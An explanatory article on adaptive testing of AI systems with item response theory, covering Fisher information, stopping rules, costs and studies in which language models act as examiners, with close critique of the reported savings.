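# Large language model agents as adaptive examiners of AI systems, compared with fixed test sets

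## How fixed and adaptive tests estimate ability

In an adaptive test, each question depends on the test-taker's earlier answers. Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test was adaptive. A psychologist moved a child up or down through questions sorted by age level, skipping levels that were plainly too easy or too hard. Computers began to do the psychologist's job in the 1970s, and exams such as the GRE and GMAT now adapt to each candidate. AI researchers have begun to test AI systems adaptively too. In some designs, a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text and can follow written instructions, does part of the examiner's work. Such a model, or a team of agents built on one, is called an LLM examiner, and the AI system whose ability it helps to estimate is called the target model.

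Most tests of AI systems use a fixed test set, a list of questions that every target model receives in full and unchanged. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice set, has about 14,000 questions. Because every model takes the same test, anyone can compare their scores. Fixed sets are also expensive to run, and much of the spending yields very little information. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 figure of more than 4,000 hours of GPU time, or $10,000 in API fees, to run a single language model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks.

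### Why some questions reveal so little

An examiner learns almost nothing when a target model correctly answers a question it was almost certain to get right, or misses one it was almost certain to get wrong. *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a 1,000-item mathematics test that runs from basic arithmetic to advanced calculus. Most of the items are far too hard for a fourth-grader and far too easy for a graduate student in mathematics, so they provide little information about either person's ability. Cutting the test to ten evenly spaced questions saves time but gives a very rough estimate, because only a few of the ten are near either person's level.

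Designers of fixed tests for people usually pick questions of average difficulty, which makes the test precise for people near the average and imprecise for those far above or below it. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) gives a 50-question example. Its standard error (roughly, the typical size of the mistake in a person's estimated level) is about 0.12 for an average person and above 0.50 for someone 1.8 standard deviations higher. In Weiss's simulation, the fixed test also overestimated people at that higher level by 0.50 on average, while an adaptive test of the same length had almost no bias. The adaptive test drew its 50 questions from a larger collection, so part of the difference comes from having more hard questions available.

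Fixed tests for AI systems have the same weakness, and it gets worse as models improve, because a benchmark whose difficulty suits one year's models becomes too easy for later ones.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Saying how much a question reveals takes a model of how answers come about. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from properties of the test-taker and properties of the question. Its vocabulary is small. An item is one question or task that receives a score. Ability, written θ, is the unobserved quantity that the test tries to estimate. Difficulty, b, is the item's position on the same scale as ability, and discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates abilities near that position. The two-parameter model joins them:

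P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, a target model succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. A larger a makes the chance of success rise more steeply with ability near the item's difficulty.

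Two target models with abilities 0 and 0.5 have success chances of 50% and 62% on an item with a = 1 and b = 0, and a few dozen such items would start to show the difference. On an item with the same a but b = −4, their chances are 98.2% and 98.9%, so thousands of such items would barely separate them.

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. By convention, the average ability in a reference group is set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Zhuang and colleagues explain that an ability of 1.6 therefore means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the population whose responses were used to estimate the item parameters.

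Fisher information puts a number on what an answer is worth. It is the square of the rate at which the chance of success changes with ability, divided by the variance of the answer. Under the two-parameter model the rate is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), which leaves

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

A question's information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the target model answers correctly. This product is largest, at 0.25, when P is 0.5, and falls to 0.0099 when P is 0.99. So with equal discrimination, one question that the model has an even chance of getting right gives as much information as about 25 questions that it gets right 99% of the time. Information also grows with the square of discrimination, so doubling the discrimination of a question with P = 0.5 makes it four times as informative.

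Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total:

SE(θ) = 1/√(ΣI)

Adding up the information from each item requires local independence, which means that once ability is fixed, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Several questions about the same passage can break this condition, and so can a question that gives away part of the next answer. The sum then overstates how precisely the test measures ability.

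Calibration estimates the values of a and b from the answers of many earlier test-takers. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues did this with the answers of 184 language models on 25 datasets from HELM. They used the simpler Rasch model, in which every item has the same discrimination. They then estimated a model's ability from 50 items and used it to predict which of another 50 items the model would get right. The predictions scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison method used the model's average score as its chance of success on every new item, so it could not rank the items and necessarily scored 0.5. The score of 0.78 shows that difficulties learned from other models carry over reasonably well to a new one.

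Calibration can also use scores between right and wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits the two-parameter form to a mix of right-or-wrong scores and probabilities. The standard error formula above treats a and b as exact, whatever data they were fitted to. If the calibration was poor, the true error is larger than the formula gives, and the test itself provides no way to detect this.

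Accuracy can still be useful. The chapter *Models* in the 2026 version of *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a textbook on testing AI, explains when a plain count of correct answers is enough. If the Rasch model holds, the count contains all the information the answers give about ability, so it doesn't matter which items were answered correctly. If items differ in discrimination, each correct answer should be weighted by its item's discrimination, a. Both results apply to test-takers who answered the same items. When the items differ, a raw count mixes up the target model's ability with the difficulty of its questions.

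### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test draws its items from a stored collection called an item bank. In the standard version, the items are already calibrated, and the test runs as follows.

1. Start from an initial estimate of ability. Without prior knowledge of the target model this is usually the average, θ = 0.
2. Among the unused items, choose the one with the most Fisher information at the current estimate. If all items discriminate equally, this is the item whose difficulty lies closest to the estimate.
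3. Put the item to the target model and collect its answer.
4. Score the answer, most simply as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
5. Estimate ability again from all the answers so far.
6. Stop if the stopping rule allows it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 5 usually uses maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. In the two-parameter model, this is the θ at which the sum of a(y − P) over all items is zero, where y is the score on an item. At that θ, the weighted number of correct answers equals its expected value. A correct answer to an item with a low P raises the estimate a lot because the gap between y and P is large, while a correct answer to an easy item barely changes it.

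Maximum likelihood fails at the start of a test because the estimate of θ is infinite as long as every answer has been correct. The common remedy is to assume in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then update the estimate with each answer.

With this assumption, a short test in which every item has a = 1 starts with an ability estimate of 0 and a standard error of 1. The first item has difficulty 0 and the target model gets it right, so the estimate rises to 0.40 and the standard error falls to 0.90. The next item has difficulty 0.40 and the model gets it wrong, so the estimate drops to 0.07 and the standard error falls to 0.82. Both answers reduced the uncertainty by a similar amount, although they moved the estimate in opposite directions.

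Weiss prints a longer record, from a test designed for people that began with very hard items to get a mix of right and wrong answers as fast as possible. The test-taker got the first two items right and missed the third, which put the estimate at 2.52. Four misses in a row on items five to eight lowered it to 0.36. Six correct answers then raised it to 1.67, and after that it moved less and less. The early successes on very hard items did not leave the estimate too high, because later answers outweighed them. The test stopped at its maximum length of 40 items with an estimate of 1.55 and a standard error of 0.22, still above its target of 0.20.

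That record shows two stopping rules, a precision target and a limit on test length. Truong and Koyejo list a standard error of 0.3 as a common target. They add that cost, deadlines and the risk of test items leaking into future training data also affect when to stop testing an AI system.

Because an adaptive test matches item difficulty to the test-taker's estimated ability, a strong target model and a weak one may both answer about half the items correctly. Accuracy on an adaptive test is therefore a very poor measure of ability, and the score to report is the estimate of θ with its standard error.

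### How many questions a given precision takes

For a standard error of 0.3, the items' information must sum to 1/0.3², or about 11.1. Dividing that total by the information per item gives the number of items needed.

| Items in the test | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 1, difficulty equal to ability | 0.250 | 45 |
| a = 1, two units off target | 0.105 | 106 |
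| a = 1.5, difficulty equal to ability | 0.563 | 20 |
| a = 1.5, two units off target | 0.102 | 110 |

*Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* (Linacre, 2006) tabulates the same calculation by success rate for tests of people. It also gives 45 items when the test-taker succeeds half the time, rising to 47 at a 60% success rate, 70 at 80% and 124 at 90%. An examiner can therefore miss the ideal difficulty slightly without needing many more items, but a large miss makes the test much longer.

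The last row of the table shows that a sharply discriminating item can be worse than an ordinary one when it is off target. It is the best item to ask when its difficulty matches the model's ability, but it is slightly worse than an ordinary item at a distance of two units and much worse at three, where 246 items are needed at a = 1 and 455 at a = 1.5. This is because a more discriminating item has a narrower range of abilities over which its outcome is uncertain. The effect matters early in a test, when the ability estimate is still rough and the item that looks most informative may be far from the target model's true level.

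Guessing increases the number of items needed. On a four-option multiple-choice item, even a very weak model succeeds about a quarter of the time, and a three-parameter version of the item response model includes this minimum success rate. With a = 1 and difficulty equal to ability, each item carries 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25, so the same precision takes 75 items instead of 45.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so reducing it from 0.3 to 0.15 requires 178 well-placed items by Linacre's table. Even a standard error of 0.3 is not especially precise, since two target models measured at that level must differ by about 0.83 units for the difference to clear the usual 95% threshold.

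The comparison of 45 items with 106 also somewhat overstates the advantage of adaptive tests. No real adaptive test matches its questions to the test-taker's ability from the start, and its item bank may hold few items at the level it needs. A fixed test, meanwhile, normally includes some items at the right level. The savings on real benchmarks therefore have to be measured.

A small standard error suggests that a measurement is reliable, meaning consistent. A reliable measurement can still be wrong, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the score, and asking more questions of the same kind does not make a score more valid.

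### Four jobs an LLM examiner can take over

A formula-driven adaptive test uses a statistical rule to pick each item from a bank that was written by people or drawn from existing benchmarks beforehand. It asks no follow-up questions and grades responses against an answer key. An LLM can take over any or all of four tasks in such a test: choosing items, writing them, asking follow-up questions, and grading. Systems with similar labels differ considerably in which of these tasks they give to the LLM.

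Truong and colleagues select questions by Fisher information and use a language model to write them. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to produce questions at a requested difficulty, so that it could refill an item bank. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, divide the work in a similar way for much larger tasks. They test coding agents, which must find and repair security holes in a software project. After each round, the researchers fit a two-parameter model to the results and look for ability levels where many of the agents fall but the existing tasks provide little information. If no suitable task exists, a team of five LLM agents builds one. Software tests then grade the repair by checking that the attack fails and the program still works. The test adapts to a whole group of agents between rounds, which is a looser form of adaptation than the item-by-item loop above.

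*AgentCAT* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates adaptive tests of students. An LLM agent picks each question after the first, weighing difficulty against coverage of the subject. A separate supervisor module updates the ability estimate and uses recorded answers from real students to correct the simulated answers.

*TestAgent* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests people, and it divides the work between a statistical rule and the LLM in nearly the reverse way. The rule picks the item. The LLM then rewords it as conversation, asks again when a reply is unclear or looks like a lucky guess, and turns the reply into a score.

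| System | Test-taker | Choosing | Writing | Follow-up | Grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truong and colleagues | Language models | Formula | LLM | None | Right-or-wrong scoring |
| Luo and colleagues | Coding agents | Formula | LLM agents | None | Mainly software tests |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated students | LLM agent | Existing bank | None | Simulated answers, corrected from records |
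| Yu and colleagues | People | Formula | Existing bank, reworded by LLM | LLM | LLM |

Mistakes in the four jobs affect the ability estimate differently. An LLM that chooses badly from a well-calibrated bank mostly wastes questions, because poorly matched items carry little information. The standard error stays high, which indicates that the test needs to continue. Writing new items is riskier because their difficulty must be predicted without any earlier answers. If the prediction is wrong, the ability estimate shifts, but the standard error does not increase to reflect the mistake. Follow-up questions can leak hints, and they make answers depend on one another, which violates local independence. A grading mistake changes y itself, the only data from the target model that the estimate uses. If the grader consistently favours one model's style of answer, a longer test will reduce the standard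 error without removing the bias.

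## How much adaptive choice saves without a language model

Using a language model to pick test questions is worthwhile only if it works better than a formula, which needs very little computation. Several teams have used formulas to run adaptive tests on AI systems, and they report savings that are often above 90%. Most of those figures compare the adaptive test with a full benchmark, which is a weak baseline because a random sample of the benchmark also uses far fewer questions and is often nearly as accurate. Compared with another short test, which is fairer, adaptive choice still saves from about a third to perhaps four-fifths of the questions, depending on the item bank.

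### Savings against a full benchmark

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive test called ATLAS, described in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, from a public leaderboard's records of several thousand language models' answers to five benchmarks. For HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark about how everyday situations continue, they calibrated 5,600 items on the answers of 3,467 models and tried the adaptive test on another 386. After each answer, ATLAS ranks the unused items by Fisher information and picks one at random from the top five, so that the same few items don't appear in every test. A test ends when the standard error falls to a chosen threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

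With the standard-error threshold at 0.1, ATLAS used 41 HellaSwag items on average. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 items by an average of 0.157, on a scale where models typically differ by about one unit. That is a good result for 41 items, but it is about twice the difference of 0.08 expected from a standard error of 0.1. Loosening the threshold to 0.2 or 0.3 cut the test to 30 items and raised the average difference only slightly, to 0.163 and 0.165. At those settings the tests ended at the minimum length, so the precision rule had almost no effect.

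ATLAS replayed answers that were already on record. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran a live adaptive test on 38 models. Their bank holds 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam for medical students, with item parameters based on the answers of more than 40,000 students. Each model answered the whole bank and then took a separate adaptive test, which stopped once the standard error was at most 0.3. (The simulations behind that choice used 0.316, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.90.)

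The adaptive test used 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the bank, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. Some models of middling ability needed only 23 items, while OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the group, needed 73 because even the hardest items in the bank were too easy for it.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. That seems inconsistent with the test's precision. More than half of the neighbouring pairs in the full-bank ranking differ by 0.05 or less, and each estimate from the 37-item adaptive test has a standard error near 0.3. At that precision, a pair 0.05 apart should swap places almost half the time. The correlation of 0.988 is still believable, because the models range from −0.79 to 2.25.

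### How much of the saving comes from choosing

The medical study includes a comparison that isolates the effect of adaptive choice. In a simulation with 3,600 artificial test-takers, Zheng and colleagues chose items from the same bank either by Fisher information or at random, and stopped both tests at a standard error of 0.316. The adaptive test needed 58 items and the random one needed 89. Random sampling with a stopping rule therefore shortens the test from 2,815 items to 89, and adaptive choice reduces those 89 by about a third.

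Adaptive tests were also more accurate for the 38 real models, with a typical error of 0.150, against 0.174 for random tests of the same length. A single random test would typically have a larger error than this, because Zheng and colleagues averaged 100 random tests per model, which removed most of the noise. Even with this averaging, the random tests underestimated the strongest models and ranked o1 third.

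ATLAS shows a larger advantage on some benchmarks. A random sample of 100 HellaSwag items gave an average ability error of 0.240. If that error shrinks with the square root of test length, random sampling would need about 230 items to match the accuracy ATLAS reached with 41, so ATLAS needed around four-fifths fewer. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, the same calculation suggests that 70 adaptive items match about 116 random ones, a reduction of 40%.

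A likely reason for the spread is that some banks have more varied items than others. Most of the medical items have difficulties within a few tenths of a unit of each other and nearly equal discrimination, so it matters little which one the examiner asks next. The choice matters much more in a bank that mixes very easy, very hard and badly written items.

The advantage also shrinks when the goal is to predict a model's accuracy on the full benchmark. On HellaSwag, ATLAS was off by 2.0 percentage points with 41 items, compared with 2.4 for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 48 adaptive items did slightly worse than 100 random ones (2.3 points against 2.1). Halving the number of questions is still useful, but the error barely changes with test length. On WinoGrande it was 5.0 points with 32 adaptive items and 4.8 with 70, so a random sample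 much shorter than 100 might have done about as well.

### Better scoring or better questions

An adaptive test usually picks different questions and also scores the answers by estimated ability instead of accuracy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) separated these two changes. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, always asks the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate, and stops after a fixed number of items. The item parameters came from the results of 102 language models on the same leaderboard that ATLAS used.

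The researchers tested six language models on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 versions of each model saved during its training. They compared Fluid Benchmarking with two controls that used randomly chosen items, one scored by accuracy and the other by IRT ability. The difference between the controls shows the effect of IRT scoring, and the difference between the IRT control and Fluid Benchmarking shows the effect of adaptive choice.

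The first measure, rank distance, is the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks meant to test the same ability. The second is how much a model's score jumps between neighbouring saved versions, relative to its total progress over training. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Jumpiness, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
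| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

At 100 items, better scoring accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in rank distance, and adaptive choice accounts for the rest. By 500 items, adaptive choice adds almost nothing to that improvement. It has a larger effect on jumpiness, where it accounts for about 85% of the improvement at 100 items. In this experiment, then, adaptive choice mostly made scores steadier. This is very useful to a team watching a training run, where a jumpy curve can hide real progress. Steadiness matters less to someone comparing the reasoning of two finished models, who could get most of the improvement in ranking by scoring a random sample with IRT.

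Hofmann and colleagues also found that Fluid Benchmarking almost never selected mislabelled questions. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive test. Questions with a wrong answer key tend to have low discrimination, so the formula rarely selects them. The designer of a fixed test could use the same calibration data to exclude them.

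### What a change of rank proves

Li and colleagues ranked more than 3,000 models by accuracy and again by ability. Depending on the benchmark, between 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places. These shifts do not prove that ordinary benchmarks put many models in the wrong order or that adaptive testing corrects the order.

However, both rankings used every item in the bank and differed only in scoring, so adaptive selection played no part in the comparison. Anyone with the calibrated item parameters could produce the same change in ranking from a fixed test set.

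Ten places is also a short distance in a list of 3,000. If the models' accuracies were spread evenly between 30% and 90%, there would be 50 models per percentage point, and ten places would correspond to 0.2 points. The sampling error of an 80% score on 5,600 questions is about 0.5 points, so a different set of 5,600 questions of the same kind could move many models that far. If at most 31% of models moved more than ten places, at least 69% moved ten or fewer, so the two rankings agree closely.

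Li and colleagues offer some evidence that ranking models by ability is better than ranking them by accuracy. They split each benchmark at random into halves and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings agreed slightly better when they used ability, with the correlation rising from 0.943 to 0.981 on WinoGrande and from 0.994 to 0.996 on HellaSwag. Part of that gain is nearly automatic, because IRT scoring gives less weight to items that disagree with the rest of the test. Comparing different benchmarks gives stronger evidence. Rankings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated at 0.504 with rankings on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions when both used accuracy, and at 0.738 when both used ability. This is reasonable evidence that ability scores carry over better to related questions, but it supports the scoring model and doesn't test adaptive choice.

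Li and colleagues also report two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the harder items, which counted for more because they also discriminated better between models. This may be a reason to prefer the first model if hard cases matter, but perhaps not if users ask mostly easy questions.

### Short tests chosen in advance

An evaluator can also shorten a test by picking a small set of questions once and giving it to every model. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, and a large share of the methods work this way. Some sort the questions by difficulty and take one from each level. Others group questions that the same models tend to get right, and keep one from each group. The evaluator can then estimate the full score by weighting each question by the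 size of its group, or by using IRT to predict the answers to the questions left out.

Such subsets vary a lot in quality. Li and colleagues tested several published ones, including two from the metabench collection. On WinoGrande, a metabench subset of 133 items had an error of 0.152, about the same as the 0.155 ATLAS achieved with 70 items. On HellaSwag, the metabench subsets had errors of 0.514 and 1.570, much worse than a random sample. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, metabench with about 143 items per benchmark nearly tied with Fluid Benchmarking on rank distance (8.7 against 8.6), but its scores fluctuated more than three times as much.

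Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, compared adaptive selection with fixed subsets on six safety benchmarks, where an item counts as passed if the model responds safely. They measured how many items each method needed to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking with a correlation above 0.90. Adaptive selection saved at least 80% of the items on every benchmark where it could reach that level, and 99.9% on the best one. Fixed subsets saved almost the same share, between 80% and 99.8%. Each trial ranked only ten models, though, and a very short test can often put ten models roughly in order if they differ widely, so these results are weak evidence of how many items a precise score would need.

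### A test under working conditions

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) provides the most practical comparison. It studied an analytics agent, an AI system that answers questions about data by calling other software. The agent has tens of thousands of monthly users, and its developers test it repeatedly as they change it. Each run of the main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours. She and Lin calibrated on the earlier half of 574 past runs, then used the later half to test how well a partial run would have predicted the full pass rate.

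They tried the standard adaptive loop, which assumes a single ability, and a second adaptive method that assumes several abilities and chooses the question that most reduces the overall uncertainty about them. Their preferred fixed subset has one question from each level of difficulty. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed subset by difficulty | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
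| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The one-ability version did badly in short tests. At 50 questions it was clearly worse than a random sample, and it didn't match the fixed subset until 200. A question can be informative about one general ability but a poor guide to the rest of the benchmark. If a change to the agent breaks only one kind of task, the score on a test that tracks a single ability may hardly change.

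The version with several abilities had a lower error than the difficulty-based subset at every length. (At 50 questions, a different fixed subset, built by grouping questions with similar past results, matched its error of 2.77 points.) With 200 questions its error was 1.03 points, and by interpolation the difficulty-based subset would need about 290 to match that. With 100 questions it matched the difficulty-based subset with 150. In both comparisons it needed about a third fewer questions, close to the figure from the medical simulation.

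She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subset. Their evaluation system runs questions in parallel, and adaptive selection would have forced it to wait for each answer. With a fixed subset, the developers also know the workload in advance and can check whether the new version of the agent still gets any particular question right. For this team, those advantages outweighed an extra error of 0.37 points at 200 questions.

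The fixed subset also worked on five other families of agents without recalibration, with an error of 1.47 points at 200 questions. A subset built from a single day's 14 runs did about as well as one built from four weeks of data. She and Lin did not test whether the adaptive methods transfer equally well.

### When to stop

Much of the saving in an adaptive test comes from ending it early, which an evaluator can do without choosing questions adaptively. In statistics, optimal stopping means collecting another observation only while its expected value outweighs the resources needed to collect it. Most AI evaluations that stop early use a simpler rule and end the test once the estimate is precise enough.

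*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. It needs no calibrated item bank. The evaluator asks questions in random order, and the tool stops when the 97% interval around the score is narrower than a set width, such as five percentage points. In nine trials, each with 200 questions and up to ten attempts per question, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts and changed the final scores by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten attempts per question leave many that can be cut, and Pilditch notes that smaller designs will save less.

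A narrow interval can still miss the true value. In a simulation of right-or-wrong scoring, Pilditch found that intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. It is also hard at first to tell a model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts from one that never succeeds, so the tool requires much more evidence when the measured success rate is below 1%.

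The right test length also depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Hofmann and colleagues ran one test until its standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in the tested model's training and more than 80 midway through. Ling and colleagues point out that telling two very similar models apart may take almost the whole benchmark, whatever the stopping rule.

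### The full cost

The number of questions per test is only one part of the bill. A rough formula for the total is

total cost = K + T × n × (c + e)

where K is the cost of calibration, T is the number of tests, n is the number of questions in each, c is the cost of getting and grading one answer from the target model, and e is the cost of choosing the question.

Published studies often treat K as zero because the calibration data already existed. For HellaSwag, Li and colleagues used 3,467 models' answers to 5,600 items, or about 19 million answers. Replacing a 100-question random test with a 41-question adaptive one saves 59 answers per test. If every answer costs the same, an evaluator who had to buy the calibration answers would break even after about 330,000 tests. Calibration can use far fewer models. With 102, the number Hofmann and colleagues used, the break-even point would be near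 10,000 tests, which is still more than most evaluators could run.

Calibration makes more sense for the production agent. Its 287 calibration runs contain about 149,000 answers, and the better adaptive method needs roughly 130 fewer questions per run than a random sample for the same error. The questions saved would therefore match the answers used for calibration after about 1,150 runs, and the agent's development generates tens of thousands. The developers had also already done the calibration runs for other reasons. However, calibration goes out of date as new models appear, so someone has to renew it.

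The cost per answer, c, can rise in an adaptive test because strong models get harder questions, and reasoning models tend to write more before answering those. In the medical study, o1 used about 800 tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) per question on the full bank and about 1,030 on the adaptive test, so the adaptive test saved a slightly smaller share of tokens than of questions. The difference could be much larger in agent benchmarks, where a hard task can take many times as many steps as an easy one.

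### Fewer questions can take longer

The questions in a fixed test can all be sent at once, but in an adaptive test each answer is needed before the next question can be chosen.

Zheng and colleagues report that the full medical bank of 2,815 questions took an average of 24,673 seconds per model, nearly seven hours, while the adaptive test took 505 seconds for 37 questions. If the full bank's questions were asked one after another, sending 49 at a time would finish the bank in about the same time as the adaptive test. A fixed test of 89 questions, sent all at once, would take only as long as its slowest answer.

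The effect is worse for slow tasks. The production agent's full benchmark takes three hours with questions running in parallel. If it runs three questions at a time, asking 200 adaptively, one by one, would take about three and a half hours. If it runs ten at a time, the adaptive test would take more than eleven hours, almost four times as long as the full benchmark, despite using 61% fewer questions.

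An evaluator with many target models can test them side by side, which keeps the machines busy even though each test is slow. The examiner can also choose questions in batches of ten or twenty and update its estimate after each batch. Ling and colleagues describe methods that use only two rounds. Every model first answers the same small set of questions, and the results determine one tailored batch for each model, which can run in parallel. Batching loses some of the benefit of adapting after every answer, but it suits cases where a result is needed soon.

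### What an LLM examiner adds to the bill

When a formula chooses the questions, e is close to zero. ATLAS, working from recorded answers, took between 9 and 76 seconds of computing per model for an entire test. An LLM examiner instead needs a model call for every question, and each call may have to include the whole test so far.

Leaving calibration aside, how much it is worth spending to choose each question depends on how many questions an adaptive test saves. If it needs two-thirds as many questions as a good fixed test, it is cheaper only when choosing a question costs less than half as much as getting an answer to it. If it needs one-fifth as many, choosing can cost up to four times as much as answering. On multiple-choice tests, where an answer may be a single letter, an examiner that reads a long history and reasons about it could easily exceed that limit. When each item is an hour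 of work by a coding agent, the examiner's call costs very little by comparison, but asking one question at a time also delays these tests the most.

If an LLM picks questions from a calibrated bank only as well as the Fisher information formula does, it adds cost and delay without any benefit. It is worth using only if it finds better questions than the formula does, or if it works where there is no calibration data for the formula to use.

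## Letting a language model decide what to ask next

The Fisher information formula uses only the current ability estimate and each item's difficulty and discrimination, and ignores the text of the question. A question about cell biology and one about tax law are interchangeable if their difficulty and discrimination match, and a test can include several near-copies of one question if those have the highest Fisher information. A language model can read the questions, so it could spread them across the subject, go back to a topic where the target model did badly, and give a reason for each choice.

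Few published systems test this idea cleanly. In some, a formula still selects the next question and the LLM does other work. In others, the LLM chooses only from a short list that rules have already filtered.

### A formula behind the conversation

Yu and colleagues describe TestAgent, their system for testing people, as an LLM-powered agent, but a statistical rule picks its questions. They tried three rules: Fisher information, a related measure that covers a range around the person's estimated ability, and a method that picks the question likely to change that estimate most.

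The LLM conducts the conversation and scores the replies. It looks for unclear answers, lucky guesses, deliberate mistakes, and confident answers without reasons. It treats an answer as a possible guess if the answer is improbable at the current ability estimate, and may then ask again. This is risky early in a test, when the estimate is rough and a surprising correct answer may be the best sign that the estimate is too low.

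Yu and colleagues ran each rule with and without the LLM on a personality test, a mental health questionnaire and a set of mathematics questions. They report that after five questions the LLM improved predictions of a person's other answers by a relative 0.91% in accuracy and 1.77% in AUC, which measures how well the predictions separate one kind of answer from another. In the printed results, average accuracy rises by about 0.6 percentage points, from 60.9% to 61.5%. AUC rises by about 0.7 points, a relative gain closer to 1.2% than the reported 1.77%. Most of the individual results have a margin of one or two points, so gains this small may be noise.

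The larger claim is that TestAgent estimates ability equally well with 20% fewer questions. The figure comes from a simulation that compared the estimate after each question with the estimate from a person's answers to the whole question bank. The same rules chose the questions with and without the LLM, so the reduction is not evidence that an LLM chooses questions better. If the reduction is real, it comes from the rewording, the repeated questions and the interpretation of replies.

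The calibration data are also partly artificial. GPT-4 simulated test-takers with different personalities and abilities, and the researchers fitted the question parameters to its answers. Those parameters may therefore describe GPT-4's simulated answers better than those of real people.

Fifty volunteers took both TestAgent and a conventional personality test, then rated each from 1 to 5. They clearly preferred TestAgent for speed, fluency and interaction, and by a smaller margin for how accurately the result described them. A pleasant conversation may help a person answer honestly, but there is no obvious reason for it to help in a test of an AI system.

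Yu and colleagues also examined 50 failures. In 34% of them the LLM made something up in a reply or summary, and in 28% it dropped the examiner's role and took on another identity. Another 26% contained unnecessary chat, and in the remaining 12% the LLM judged something to be wrong when it was correct. An LLM examiner can therefore damage a test even when a formula picks every question.

### Choosing a topic and leaving the item to rules

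The LLM has more influence in AgentCAT, the simulated student test by Zhou and colleagues. At each step it receives the ability estimate, the result of the last question, the links between topics and a summary of the unused questions. It then chooses a topic and one of six question groups, each defined by one of three levels of difficulty and one of two levels of discrimination.

Rules then search the chosen group for a question whose difficulty is within 0.25 units of the estimated ability. If there is none, they search the rest of the topic with a looser limit of 0.40, then neighbouring topics, and finally the whole bank. The formula for scoring candidates weights difficulty mismatch ten times as heavily as topic match, so the rules can override the LLM's choice of topic to avoid a question of unsuitable difficulty.

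Zhou and colleagues tested the system on simulated students based on real records, 30 from a mathematics platform and 30 from an online course about wine. By questions 15 to 20, it estimated ability about as accurately as Fisher selection did. Results were also similar whichever of four LLMs selected the questions. The researchers reasonably credit the system's design for this consistency. The consistency also suggests that the LLM's judgement mattered little, because otherwise an LLM that judged questions better should have produced better estimates.

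The AgentCAT paper argues that using an LLM to choose questions helps the test recover from underestimating a strong student. Suppose such a student makes a few early mistakes. The ability estimate drops, so the Fisher formula selects easy questions. The student gets these right, but correct answers to easy questions reveal little about a strong student, so the estimate stays too low for a long time. AgentCAT sometimes moves to a neighbouring topic and a different difficulty, which can expose the error in the estimate sooner.

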